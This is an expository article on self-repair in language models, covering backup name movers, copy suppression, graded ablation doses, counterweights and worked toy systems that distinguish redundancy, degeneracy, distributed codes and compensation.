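Cancellation between components is also common when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the stream. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average between adjacent layers was about −0.2. If the two contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

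The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through training, began to appear by 21 percent and then strengthened, so the model learns it.

Two layers could oppose each other without either affecting the other, for instance if both responded to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed how much of one layer's contribution reached the next. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened almost in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially in the earlier layers. This looks like self-repair, but the researchers note that such a large change puts the model in a state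 it never normally reaches, and that the effect may be unrelated to the correction they observed in ordinary runs.

They also measured how the second layer responds to small changes in different directions. Among the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, the responses to a change of 1 clustered around two values: −1, which cancels the change, and about 0.5, which adds to it in the same direction. If these proportions also held for large changes, removing a contribution of the first kind would leave the layers' combined output unchanged, while removing one of the second kind would change it by one and a half times the contribution's size.

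Patrawala and colleagues did not find this opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2 still shows self-repair, both in the name-completion task and on ordinary text, so correction by the next layer cannot be the only source.

### Why models compensate

McGrath and colleagues point out that the ability to cope with losing a layer seems to waste parameters, because nobody removes a model's layers in normal use. One proposed explanation is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some units so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and Wang and colleagues suggested that this had produced its backup heads. But the Chinchilla model, which Google DeepMind trained without any form of dropout, still compensated. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it may have encouraged it in GPT-2.

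McGrath's group suggests that training might have a similar effect by itself. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate the damage will do better during the rest of training. The group calls this a conjecture and offers no direct evidence for it.

Some compensation may have no benefit. Normalisation offsets losses merely because it divides by the length of the residual stream, although Rushing and Nanda write that they at first assumed self-repair was purposeful. They think other instances of self-repair may also be side effects, but normalisation explains only part of what they measured. An ablation can also create internal states that no input would produce, and training has not shaped how the model behaves in them.

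They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the stream contains a rough guess at the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error. On this view, several heads may be able to perform the same task, such as copying a name. The first to do so also leaves a signal that the task is complete, and later heads then do less. If an experimenter removes the first head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task.

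Several of their observations fit this account. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when all the name movers are intact. In the name-completion task, they also started copying names when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. This shows that the backups can respond to the same input as the name movers. But the experiment bypasses every component between the two groups, so it cannot show that the name movers' output normally suppresses the backups.

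A more specific test was to add a head's own output to the stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less to the right token the more of its output was added, as one would expect if that output signalled that the task was complete. Other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

Rushing and Nanda also present evidence against the hypothesis. They report informally that some basic types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired. Many tasks also depend on a sequence of different steps. For example, the name movers depend on a signal from the S-inhibition heads that another name mover could not supply. Iterative inference is therefore a plausible account of tasks that several heads can perform, but it does not explain compensation in general.

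Patrawala and colleagues suggest another reason for the opposition between adjacent layers. One layer may write features for several interpretations of a token, and the next may cancel those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the first layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel the wrong ones. Consistent with this, the number of corrections per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of additional context. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly, and it concerns an intact model. It would explain self-repair only if removing the first layer's features also removed the cancellations.

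### Freezing the part that responds

To measure how much part B's response offsets the loss of part A, a researcher removes A twice, once with B free to respond and once with B frozen at its output from the intact run. For example, A might contribute 2 to a score and B might contribute 1, with B's contribution rising to 2.2 when A is missing.

| Intervention | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
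| Remove A, B free to respond | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Remove A, B frozen | 1 | 2 |
| Remove B | 2 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 3 |

Freezing B raises the loss from 0.8 to 2, so B's response had offset 1.2. The interaction is also 1.2, since removing both causes a loss of 3 and the separate losses add up to 1.8. But two copies under a ceiling also have a positive interaction. Freezing distinguishes the two cases. If a copy does not respond, freezing it doesn't change its output, so the loss from removing the other copy stays at zero.

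The researcher has to freeze the final normalisation in both runs, or the normalisation may offset part of the loss while B is frozen. Other components may also respond, so freezing each in turn and then all together is useful. With A removed, a frozen B still gives the output it had when A was present, a combination that the model would not normally reach. The researcher also cannot tell from the size of the response whether B began to support the answer or stopped opposing it.

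In this example, removing A has an effect of 0.8 if B is intact and free to respond, but 2 if B is frozen or already gone. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant or important. The answer depends on the parts that compensate for the head. Removing it does little harm while they still work, but may do serious harm once they do not.

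## Whether a compensating part switches on or was already opposing the part removed

When part B contributes more after part A is removed, B may have been dormant in the intact system and become active because A was lost. Or B may already have been opposing A and stopped once A was gone.

Removing A completely cannot distinguish these explanations, because it gives only two measurements of B, one with A present and one without it. In the example used to explain freezing, B's contribution rose from 1 to 2.2 when A was missing. Weakening A's signal in steps can distinguish them. If B switches on once less than, say, 40 percent of the signal is left, its contribution stays flat and then jumps. If B always subtracts a fixed multiple of A's signal (a standing coupling), its contribution rises in a straight line as the signal weakens.

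| Share of A's signal left | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's contribution if it switches on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| B's contribution under a standing coupling | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

In the bottom row, B contributes 2.2 − 1.2*s*, where *s* is the share of A's signal that is left. B supports the answer throughout, but A's signal reduces its contribution. A part can also contribute zero without being switched off. If the formula were 1.2 − 1.2*s*, B would contribute nothing in the intact system and would look dormant, even though A's signal was still reducing its contribution by the full 1.2.

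### Copy suppression

The first detailed example of standing opposition in a language model was head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), the head mainly lowers the logit of any token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. This behavior explains 76.9 percent of the head's impact, according to the paper's abstract. By discouraging naive copying, it also improves the model's calibration (how well its probabilities match how often it is right). The other negative name mover, 11.10, does the same to a lesser extent, according to an accompanying post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*.

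In the name-completion task, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary". Removing the name movers weakens that prediction and leaves the head less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda describe this as a partial explanation of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. Reduced suppression can only bring the head's contribution up to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 began to favour the right name. The same rule could also produce that result if the damaged model favoured "John" and the head suppressed that name instead.

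Copy suppression may also matter outside this task. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of how models handle prompts that contradict a known fact, suggests that heads favouring the factual answer work through general copy suppression.

### Measuring an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that standing opposition is the single explanation for self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. They tested four instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model had to say whether a factual statement was true or false. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one that differed in one detail, and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 per model. The score is the average logit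 of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's.

In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for much of this judgement. Replacing the core's values with those it had on the opposite statement cut the score by 53 to 57 percent.

To weaken the core by degrees, they defined a scale on which +1 is the core neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between them. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives a dose of

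λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, *m* is 4 and Δ is −4, so a value of 6 is a dose of +1, 4 is 0 and 2 is −1.

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which for the true statement is a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. This reverses the signal at twice its normal strength instead of removing it. For the false statement Δ is +4, so the dose is +2 and the signal doubles. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the reference set contains equally many true and false statements, but the dose can be large for a pair with similar values, and in one case it reached 5.1. Resample ablation has almost no effect if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and reverses the signal if it comes from the opposite kind. Uneven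 doses may therefore explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found from token to token.

### A straight line for each component

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components contributed at each dose. They replaced a component's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the score fell. A fall means that the component was supporting the right answer, and a rise means that it was opposing it. They found that the contribution E roughly followed a line:

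E(λ) = own + γλ

At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both statements, so it cannot help to tell them apart. The component's remaining contribution, called "own", comes from information it gets by other routes. The slope γ measures how the core's signal affects the component's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on and so contributes less when the signal weakens.

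One neuron in Mistral has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model, it contributes about −0.8 to the score. Removing the core's signal (a dose of 0) would raise this contribution by 0.4, to about −0.4, so the neuron would still oppose the right answer. At a dose of −1, its contribution is about zero.

The researchers studied directions, their term for single neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and combinations of these derived from the weight matrices. They used only the weights to find the tokens that each direction raises or lowers most, and selected the directions for which those tokens include a word for truth or falsity. The core could affect 81 of the selected directions.

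Of these 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The researchers fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. At these test doses, the lines explained from 65 percent of the variation in Mistral to 91 percent in Llama (out-of-sample R²). The typical error was 9 percent of the range of a direction's responses. The same pattern appeared in versions of the models without instruction training. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the neurons the researchers checked.

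A reliable slope can be small. The steepest in Llama was −0.032, while the model's average score was about 3.9. The steepest in Qwen was −1.16.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared the slopes with the weights. A core neuron adds to the residual stream along a fixed vector, and a later component reads the stream through its own weights. The more closely the vector and those weights aligned, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment does not show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the component's contribution in the intact model. It also does not rule out switching, because a neuron that switches on when the core's signal disappears has to read that signal too, so its weights could be just as well aligned.

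### From a line to a standing coupling

Ahmad and colleagues start from the claim that every ablation of the core is some dose on their scale. They find that later components respond in proportion to the dose, and infer that the coupling was already active before the ablation. They conclude that self-repair is the release of this coupling, and that no reserve component has to switch on.

The claim about doses follows from algebra when the task has two answers and the core signal varies along one dimension. With more than two answers, the same ablation can be a different dose for each later component.

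The evidence that responses are proportional is good but limited to doses between −1 and +1. For most directions the response flattens beyond −1, and only 10 of the 68 stay on their straight line. Even within the range, the responses curve slightly. A curve through the three fitted doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. The curvature hardly changed the estimated slopes. The researchers acknowledge that their test shows the response is smooth but does not establish that it is linear.

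A more serious doubt is that each point on a line is an average over hundreds of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly for every statement, but at a dose that varied between statements, the average would still change gradually. If the thresholds were spread evenly between −1 and +1, the average would follow a straight line. The results therefore count against a single threshold shared by all statements, but they do not rule out abrupt switching on individual ones.

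Whether the coupling was at work before the ablation depends on the slope at a dose of +1, where the intact model operates. On a straight line, a quarter of the change between +1 and −1 has happened by +½, whereas a component with a threshold below +½ would not have changed at all. Since the lines usually predicted the half doses to within about 9 percent of the range, a long flat stretch near +1 is unlikely for most of these directions. But the lines are least reliable at +1 itself. When the researchers left out the measurements at that dose and predicted them from the other four, the typical error doubled to 18 percent.

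The conclusion about self-repair in general is the least well supported. The experiments in the four larger models cover one task and one token position. The researchers chose directions whose effect on the vocabulary was readable, so the 52 counterweights are weak evidence of how common counterweights are among all components. The researchers also acknowledge that their work does not rule out "genuine gating", in which a component has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

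### The heads of GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the method on the name-completion task. They treated two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and exchanged the two names in the sentence to get the opposite value. Ten heads that other researchers had already described lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Ahmad and colleagues assigned the roles shown in the table.

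| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
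| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

The seven heads that follow the line are all counterweights: five backups, one negative name mover and the third primary name mover. Head 10.7 accounts for about 70 percent of the sum of the seven slopes, so most of the measured coupling comes from the head that copy suppression had already explained. The backups, whose growth started the discussion of self-repair, have much smaller slopes, two of which are indistinguishable from zero.

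The count of seven depends on how the researchers analysed the data. When they chose the reference values as they did for the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes. When they left the intact model out of the fit, two of the ten lost their reliable slope, and a head that the core cannot affect gained one. Ahmad and colleagues also label nine heads as backups, counting two more in layer 9, whereas Wang and colleagues named only eight.

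A bend in one component's response can come from another component between it and the core, so a bend alone does not show that the component switches on. Head 11.10's contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, but this head receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When the researchers set 10.7 to a dose together with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, and the share of its variation that a straight line explained rose from 41 to 97 percent.

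### The case for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as a dormant branch that ablation activates, and they based their search for backups on this description. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its derivative (how much a tiny change in it would alter the output) or the effect of removing it alone.

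A small model shows how this is possible. Part A has a signal *a*, which is 1 in the intact model. Parts B and C both have an activation of 1. C is not connected to the output, while B's activation reaches it only after multiplication by a gate:

output = a + B × max(0, 0.5 − a)

With *a* = 1 the gate is 0, so changing or removing B has no effect, and B looks exactly like C. When A is removed, the gate opens to 0.5 and B contributes 0.5. This is true switching, with a threshold at *a* = 0.5. The proof shows that such a backup could exist, but not that any trained model contains one.

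The documented backups in GPT-2 small are not dormant in this strict sense. Gong and colleagues' figures show that the eight heads together already contributed 0.57 to the intact model's score. When they ranked heads by four standard measures of importance in the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 58 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The backups are therefore hard to distinguish from other active heads, which is compatible with a standing coupling.

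A standing coupling may not explain all of the backups' growth. If the dose fell from +1 to 0, the lines for the five backups that follow them would predict a combined rise of about 0.31. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight backups rose by 1.11. These figures are not directly comparable, since Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers by setting them to zero and measured only direct effects. But the gap is large enough to justify measuring both quantities on the same sentences.

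For GPT-2 small, the graded evidence favours a standing coupling in head 10.7 and, more weakly, in several backup heads. It does not show that this coupling is large enough to account for the backup behaviour.

### Experiments that could decide

The most informative test would strengthen the core's signal instead of weakening it. If a component already opposes the core in the intact model, a dose of +1.5 should make it oppose the core more strongly. If it only switches on when the core is lost, the extra signal should have no effect on it. Ahmad and colleagues did not test doses above +1. Patrawala and colleagues doubled the contribution of whole layers and found that the next layer opposed it more strongly. This supports standing opposition between adjacent layers, but not specifically in the components that repair a task.

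Small reductions in the signal, such as to +0.9, would test the same prediction from the other side. The researcher should plot the results for individual prompts, because averaging across prompts can make many abrupt changes look like a gradual one.

To find out how much self-repair each mechanism explains, the researcher would measure every later component, not just those with readable effects. The slopes at doses near +1 predict how much each component should contribute once the core is gone. If these predictions add up to the self-repair that actually occurs, standing couplings are enough to explain it. Evidence for switching would be a component that stays flat at doses near +1 and then begins to contribute as the signal disappears. The flatness would have to hold on individual prompts, with the components between that component and the core held fixed.

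### Whether standing opposition is adaptive

Ahmad and colleagues regard the release of a counterweight as passive and contrast it with a "dynamic, reactive process". In a language model with fixed weights, a counterweight and a component that switches on each follow the same rule before and after the ablation. In the small model with a gate, for example, B's rule already includes the threshold, and removing A only changes the input to that rule. Objecting to calling the release of a counterweight adaptive compensation because its rule stays the same would therefore apply equally to a component that switches on.

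A part that was already opposing the removed part still meets the definition of adaptive compensation if its effect changes after the removal. The Mistral neuron, for example, lowers the score by 0.8 in the intact model but by only 0.4 without the core's signal. The definition covers both linear and threshold responses, which differ in how the compensation works.

The sign of a component's own value matters more than the shape of its response for predicting what the damaged model can do. The Mistral neuron's own value is negative, so it still pushes towards the wrong answer without the core's signal, and removing its influence as well would raise the score. The same is true of the most prominent counterweight in each of the other three models. A component with a positive own value and a negative slope, like B in the opening example, is both a counterweight and a backup. It opposes the primary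 component's signal while that signal is present, and can support the answer after the signal has gone.

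## How the four differ and combine in a small worked example

Real networks usually combine several kinds of robustness, so the kinds are easier to compare first in systems small enough to calculate by hand. Each system below takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 1 in ordinary tests. The intact system then outputs 1, and removing part A (setting it to zero) changes that output little or not at all.

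| System | Parts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | A = x₁, B = x₁ | min(1, A + B) |
| Degenerate | A = x₁, B = x₂ | min(1, A + B) |
| Distributed | 100 units, each 0.01 × x₁; A and B are any two of them | Sum of the units |
| Compensating | A = x₁, B = max(0, x₁ − A) | A + B |
| Counterweight | A = x₁, B = −0.9 × A, C = 0.9 × x₁ | A + B + C |

In the counterweight system, A adds 1, B subtracts 0.9 and C adds 0.9. Removing A also brings B to zero, so only C's 0.9 remains. If an experimenter freezes B at −0.9 while removing A, B cancels C and the output is 0. The other outputs can be calculated in the same way.

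| Intervention | Redundant | Degenerate | Distributed | Compensating | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Remove A, B frozen | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A when x₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Remove the shared direction | – | – | 0 | – | – |
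| Interaction between A and B | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.9 |

### Telling the systems apart

On ordinary inputs, the redundant, degenerate and compensating systems respond identically to removing A, B or both, so removals alone cannot distinguish them. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing one of two motor cortex areas in mice affected performance less than silencing both. The paper offers two explanations, that the areas have a redundant role or that other areas compensated, and the result is consistent with either.

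Experiments on cancer cells have the same limitation. According to *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, these cells can often lose either gene of a duplicate pair with little effect, but die when researchers inhibit both. This is good evidence that the two genes' functions overlap, but it doesn't show whether the second gene was already active enough or became more active after the loss.

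Removing A while freezing B distinguishes the compensating system, whose output falls to 0, from the redundant and degenerate systems, whose outputs stay at 1. Gong and colleagues ran this test on the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. After removing the three name movers, they froze the backups at their intact outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore supports the answer, although 0.57 is only about a quarter of the 2.24 points of self-repair.

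Freezing B also brings the counterweight system to 0, so a researcher needs another test to distinguish it from the compensating system. Removing only B leaves the compensating system at 1 but raises the counterweight system to 1.9. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found similar rises in GPT-2 small when they replaced a head's output with the same head's output on a sentence with unrelated names. For the two negative name movers, replacing head 10.7's output raised the score by 1.25 on average, and replacing head 11.10's raised it by 0.83.

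If removing B raises the output, B opposes the answer, but it may not respond to A. If B were fixed at −0.9 regardless of A, removing it would still raise the output to 1.9. Removing A would then bring the output to 0 instead of 0.9, because B would still subtract 0.9. To show compensation, a researcher has to see both the rise when B is removed and the change in B when A is removed.

The researcher has to change the inputs to distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. When x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and A is missing, the redundant system still gives 1 because B reads x₁, while the degenerate system gives 0. With A present, both systems would give 1 on this input, since A can produce the output without B. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the redundant system gives 0 and the degenerate one gives 1, even with nothing removed.

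The distributed system is the only one of the five that loses exactly what A was contributing when A is removed. Removing the direction its units share causes a total loss, but a total loss alone does not identify a distributed code. In the redundant system, A and B also rise and fall together, so removing their shared direction amounts to removing both.

In both the compensating and the counterweight systems, B's contribution rises linearly as A weakens. Once A is gone, however, B supplies the full output in the compensating system but contributes nothing in the counterweight system.

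### Interaction as a number

The bottom row of the table comes from three losses:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

For the redundant system this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For the counterweight system, removing B gives a loss of −0.9, since the output rises, so the interaction is 0.1 − 0.1 − (−0.9) = 0.9. The same number also measures how much more B matters once A is missing:

interaction = loss from removing B when A is missing − loss from removing B when A is present

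In the compensating system, removing B lowers the output by 1 when A is absent and changes nothing when A is present. In the counterweight system, removing B changes nothing when A is absent and raises the output by 0.9 when A is present. Both interactions are positive, but B helps only in the compensating system. A researcher looking for backups should therefore report the loss from removing B both with and without A, as well as the difference between the two losses.

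Head 11.2 of GPT-2 small, one of the eight backup name movers, shows why. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing it alone raised the score by 0.36. After they had replaced the three name movers, also replacing 11.2 lowered the score by 0.24. The interaction is 0.60, and the head went from harming the answer to supporting it. A measure that ignored the direction of the effect would show only that it shrank from 0.36 to 0.24.

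A negative interaction means that each part matters less once the other is missing. This happens when both parts are needed, as in the system whose threshold only two copies together could reach. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the ways components combine into three types of gate. Under the interventions used here, an OR gate has a positive interaction, an ADDER gate has none and an AND gate has a negative one. According to the paper, a faithful account of a model's output needs only one input from each OR gate, while a complete account needs all of them. An explanation can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly while leaving out backup components.

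Researchers do not always interpret the sign this way. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Removing two of its heads together lowered the score by 0.732, while the losses from removing each head alone added up to 2.244. The paper calls the difference of −1.512 redundancy. But removing at least one of the heads alone must have lowered the score by 1.122 or more, so removing the other as well recovered part of the loss. This could not happen if the heads were two copies whose contributions add, with or without a ceiling. The paper also reports that the heads are similar, which is better evidence for overlap than the negative interaction.

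The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the score. Two identical heads that each add 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" have an interaction of 0 if the score is the logit difference, but about +41 percentage points if the score is the probability of "Mary".

Pairwise tests can also miss a function that more than two parts share. Suppose three copies each output 1 and the system outputs their sum, capped at 1. Any one copy is enough, so removing two changes nothing and all three pairwise interactions are 0. Removing all three reduces the output to 0. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which three features of an input are informative only in combination. One family of pairwise scores gives 0 for every pair, and another gives plus or minus a quarter. Neither score is enough to recover how much of the information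 is unique to one feature, how much is redundant and how much requires several features together.

Checking larger groups quickly becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Three questions instead of one scale

According to *Networked buffering*, biologists have sometimes called degeneracy "partial redundancy". The phrase suggests a single scale, from perfect copies to parts that share nothing. This scale works for comparing redundancy with degeneracy, since both concern how similar the alternatives are. A distributed code has no fixed place on it because its units are not alternatives to one another. Compensation has no fixed place either, because a part that responds to a loss may or may not be a copy of the lost part.

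We can describe these systems better by asking whether the alternatives are alike on every input, how many units each one is spread over, and whether one part's contribution depends on another's presence. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the other two, so the phenomena can occur together.

The compensating system already combines redundancy with compensation, because B is a dormant spare copy that outputs x₁, exactly as A did, once A is removed. If B instead reads the other input, so that B = max(0, x₂ − A), every removal and freezing experiment on ordinary inputs gives the same result as before. But if x₂ is 0 when A is removed, the output falls to 0. This backup is both degenerate and compensating, and a researcher would need both freezing and changed inputs to discover that.

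Some duplicate genes in yeast respond to the loss of their copy, and others do not. *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion* reports how a gene's protein level changed after researchers deleted its duplicate. The level rose or fell significantly for only 29 of the duplicates they could detect, about 15 percent. The researchers found no such response in 121 control strains, where the deleted gene was unrelated. Most duplicates that provide backup in these conditions must therefore do so without a detectable change in protein level.

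The yeast gene TDH3 belongs to the responsive minority. *Active compensation for changes in TDH3 expression mediated by direct regulators* found that its two paralogs, TDH1 and TDH2, became more active when TDH3 was less active, and less active when TDH3 was more active. A spare that only switched on after a loss would not respond to an excess. The response depends on regulatory proteins that the genes share, and the same regulation also adjusts some genes in the same metabolic pathway that are not paralogs.

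A network can also hold a distributed code twice. Suppose that two groups of 100 units both carry a signal, each unit contributes 0.01 to its group's total, and the output is the larger of the two totals. Removing all 100 units of one group leaves the output unchanged, but removing 50 units from each group halves it. Random removals would affect both groups about equally, so the output would fall almost in proportion to the number of units removed, as it does in a single distributed code. To find the second copy, a researcher would have to work out which units belong together. The groups of neurons that Doimo and colleagues found in wide image-processing networks may be organised this way.

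### A counterweight and backups in the same model

Language models can compensate in several ways at once. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six models from the Pythia family on the name-completion task. They removed heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit, then divided the resulting loss with an exact equation:

loss = direct contribution removed − suppression released − change in other components − remainder

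"Suppression released" is how much less the copy-suppression heads, such as head 10.7, lower the score after the removal. "Change in other components" covers all remaining heads and MLP layers. The remainder is whatever the components' contributions do not account for, and in these models it comes from the final normalisation.

The equation also fits the small systems. In the counterweight system, the loss is 1 − 0.9 − 0 − 0 = 0.1, and in the compensating system it is 1 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 0. In the redundant system, both middle terms are 0. The contributions of A and B add up to 2, but the ceiling limits the output to 1, so the remainder is 1 and the loss is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0.

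To find out how much each kind of response mattered, Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that had responded most helpfully to the removal, and then froze the copy-suppression heads as well. These are the results for their smallest and largest models, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss, all components free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
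| Loss, backup heads frozen | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss, backup and copy-suppression heads frozen | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the smaller model, the removal slightly improved the score. Freezing the backups changed that effect by only 0.15, while also freezing the copy-suppression heads added another 0.65 to the loss. In the larger model, the backups made a difference of 0.30 and the copy-suppression heads 0.14. These shares could change if the researchers froze the groups in the opposite order, because each group can respond to the other.

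With both groups frozen, the larger model lost 0.17 more than the removed heads had directly contributed. By the equation, the normalisation and the components still free to change must together account for this extra loss. Some of those components may have depended on the removed heads. The same removal can therefore reduce the output of components that opposed the removed heads, activate backups and disrupt other parts, while the final score measures only the net effect.

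### An order of tests after a harmless removal

When removing a component has no effect, three ordinary explanations need to be ruled out before looking for backups: the ablation may have left the signal in place, the measure may be unable to detect the damage, or the component may be irrelevant.

To check the ablation, the researcher should measure the signal that later components receive, because overwriting a value may not remove it. In the true-or-false task, setting a neuron's value to zero sometimes doubled its signal. Another part may also carry the same signal. Three of the four models in that experiment had two core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both affected more of the later components than disturbing either one. For small disturbances, the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate effects. They attribute the difference to the signal the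 untouched neuron still carries when only one is disturbed.

The choice of measure matters because the same change in logits moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring probability can miss components with a negative effect. Suppose that "Mary" leads "John" by 6 logits. Removing a head that contributes +2 lowers the probability of "Mary" by about 1.6 points, counting only the two names. Removing a counterweight head that contributes −2 raises it by only 0.2 points.

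Scoring answers as right or wrong hides even more. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from prior knowledge. Among the examples whose answer changed when the researchers removed the whole group, 85.5 percent did not change when they removed any single head. Yet removing individual heads reduced the margin in favour of that answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits across the models, so each head made a contribution that the right-or-wrong score missed. If no loss appears in the logits either, the explanation may lie in the network rather than in the measure.

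Measuring a part's contribution in the intact system helps a researcher decide whether the part is irrelevant. If the part adds substantially to the score but removing it doesn't lower the score, something must be offsetting the loss. A contribution near zero is less conclusive, because the part may affect the answer through later components, so the researcher should also check whether they respond to it. The part may also be a dormant backup, like B in the compensating system. The researcher can therefore safely call a part irrelevant only for the inputs tested and with the rest of the system intact.

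After ruling out these explanations, the researcher can compare the loss from removing the part with the part's direct contribution. If both are small and equal, the part may hold one share of a distributed function. The researcher could test this by removing increasing numbers of units, and then the direction they share.

If the loss is smaller than the removed part's direct contribution, the next step is to repeat the removal with later components frozen, starting with the normalisation, then single components, then groups. If freezing a component makes the loss larger, its response was compensating for the removal. The researcher can then remove that component from the intact system. If the score rises, the component was already opposing the answer, and weakening the first part in steps will show how closely that opposition follows the first part's signal.

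If no component responded, the remaining candidates are parts whose normal activity was already enough to maintain the output. These parts need not come later in the network, so freezing cannot find them, and there are too many combinations to test. The researcher can start with parts that have similar outputs or feed the same later component, remove each one together with the original part, and compare the interaction with that of unrelated pairs. Even if no pair has a positive interaction, there may still be a third copy.

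The comparison on changed inputs comes last, because the researcher must first know which parts to compare and roughly how each one works. If the parts reliably differ, they are degenerate. If they agree throughout, and overwriting one part's output with another's also changes nothing, the researcher can treat them as copies over the range of inputs tested.

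## Removing components together in language models

Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers its name-completion score by 0.28, and removing the eight backup name movers instead lowers it by 0.30. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads together, the score fell by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The losses from removing each of the eleven heads alone add up to only 0.67. For random sets of the same size, the sum of the separate losses roughly matched the loss from removing the heads together.

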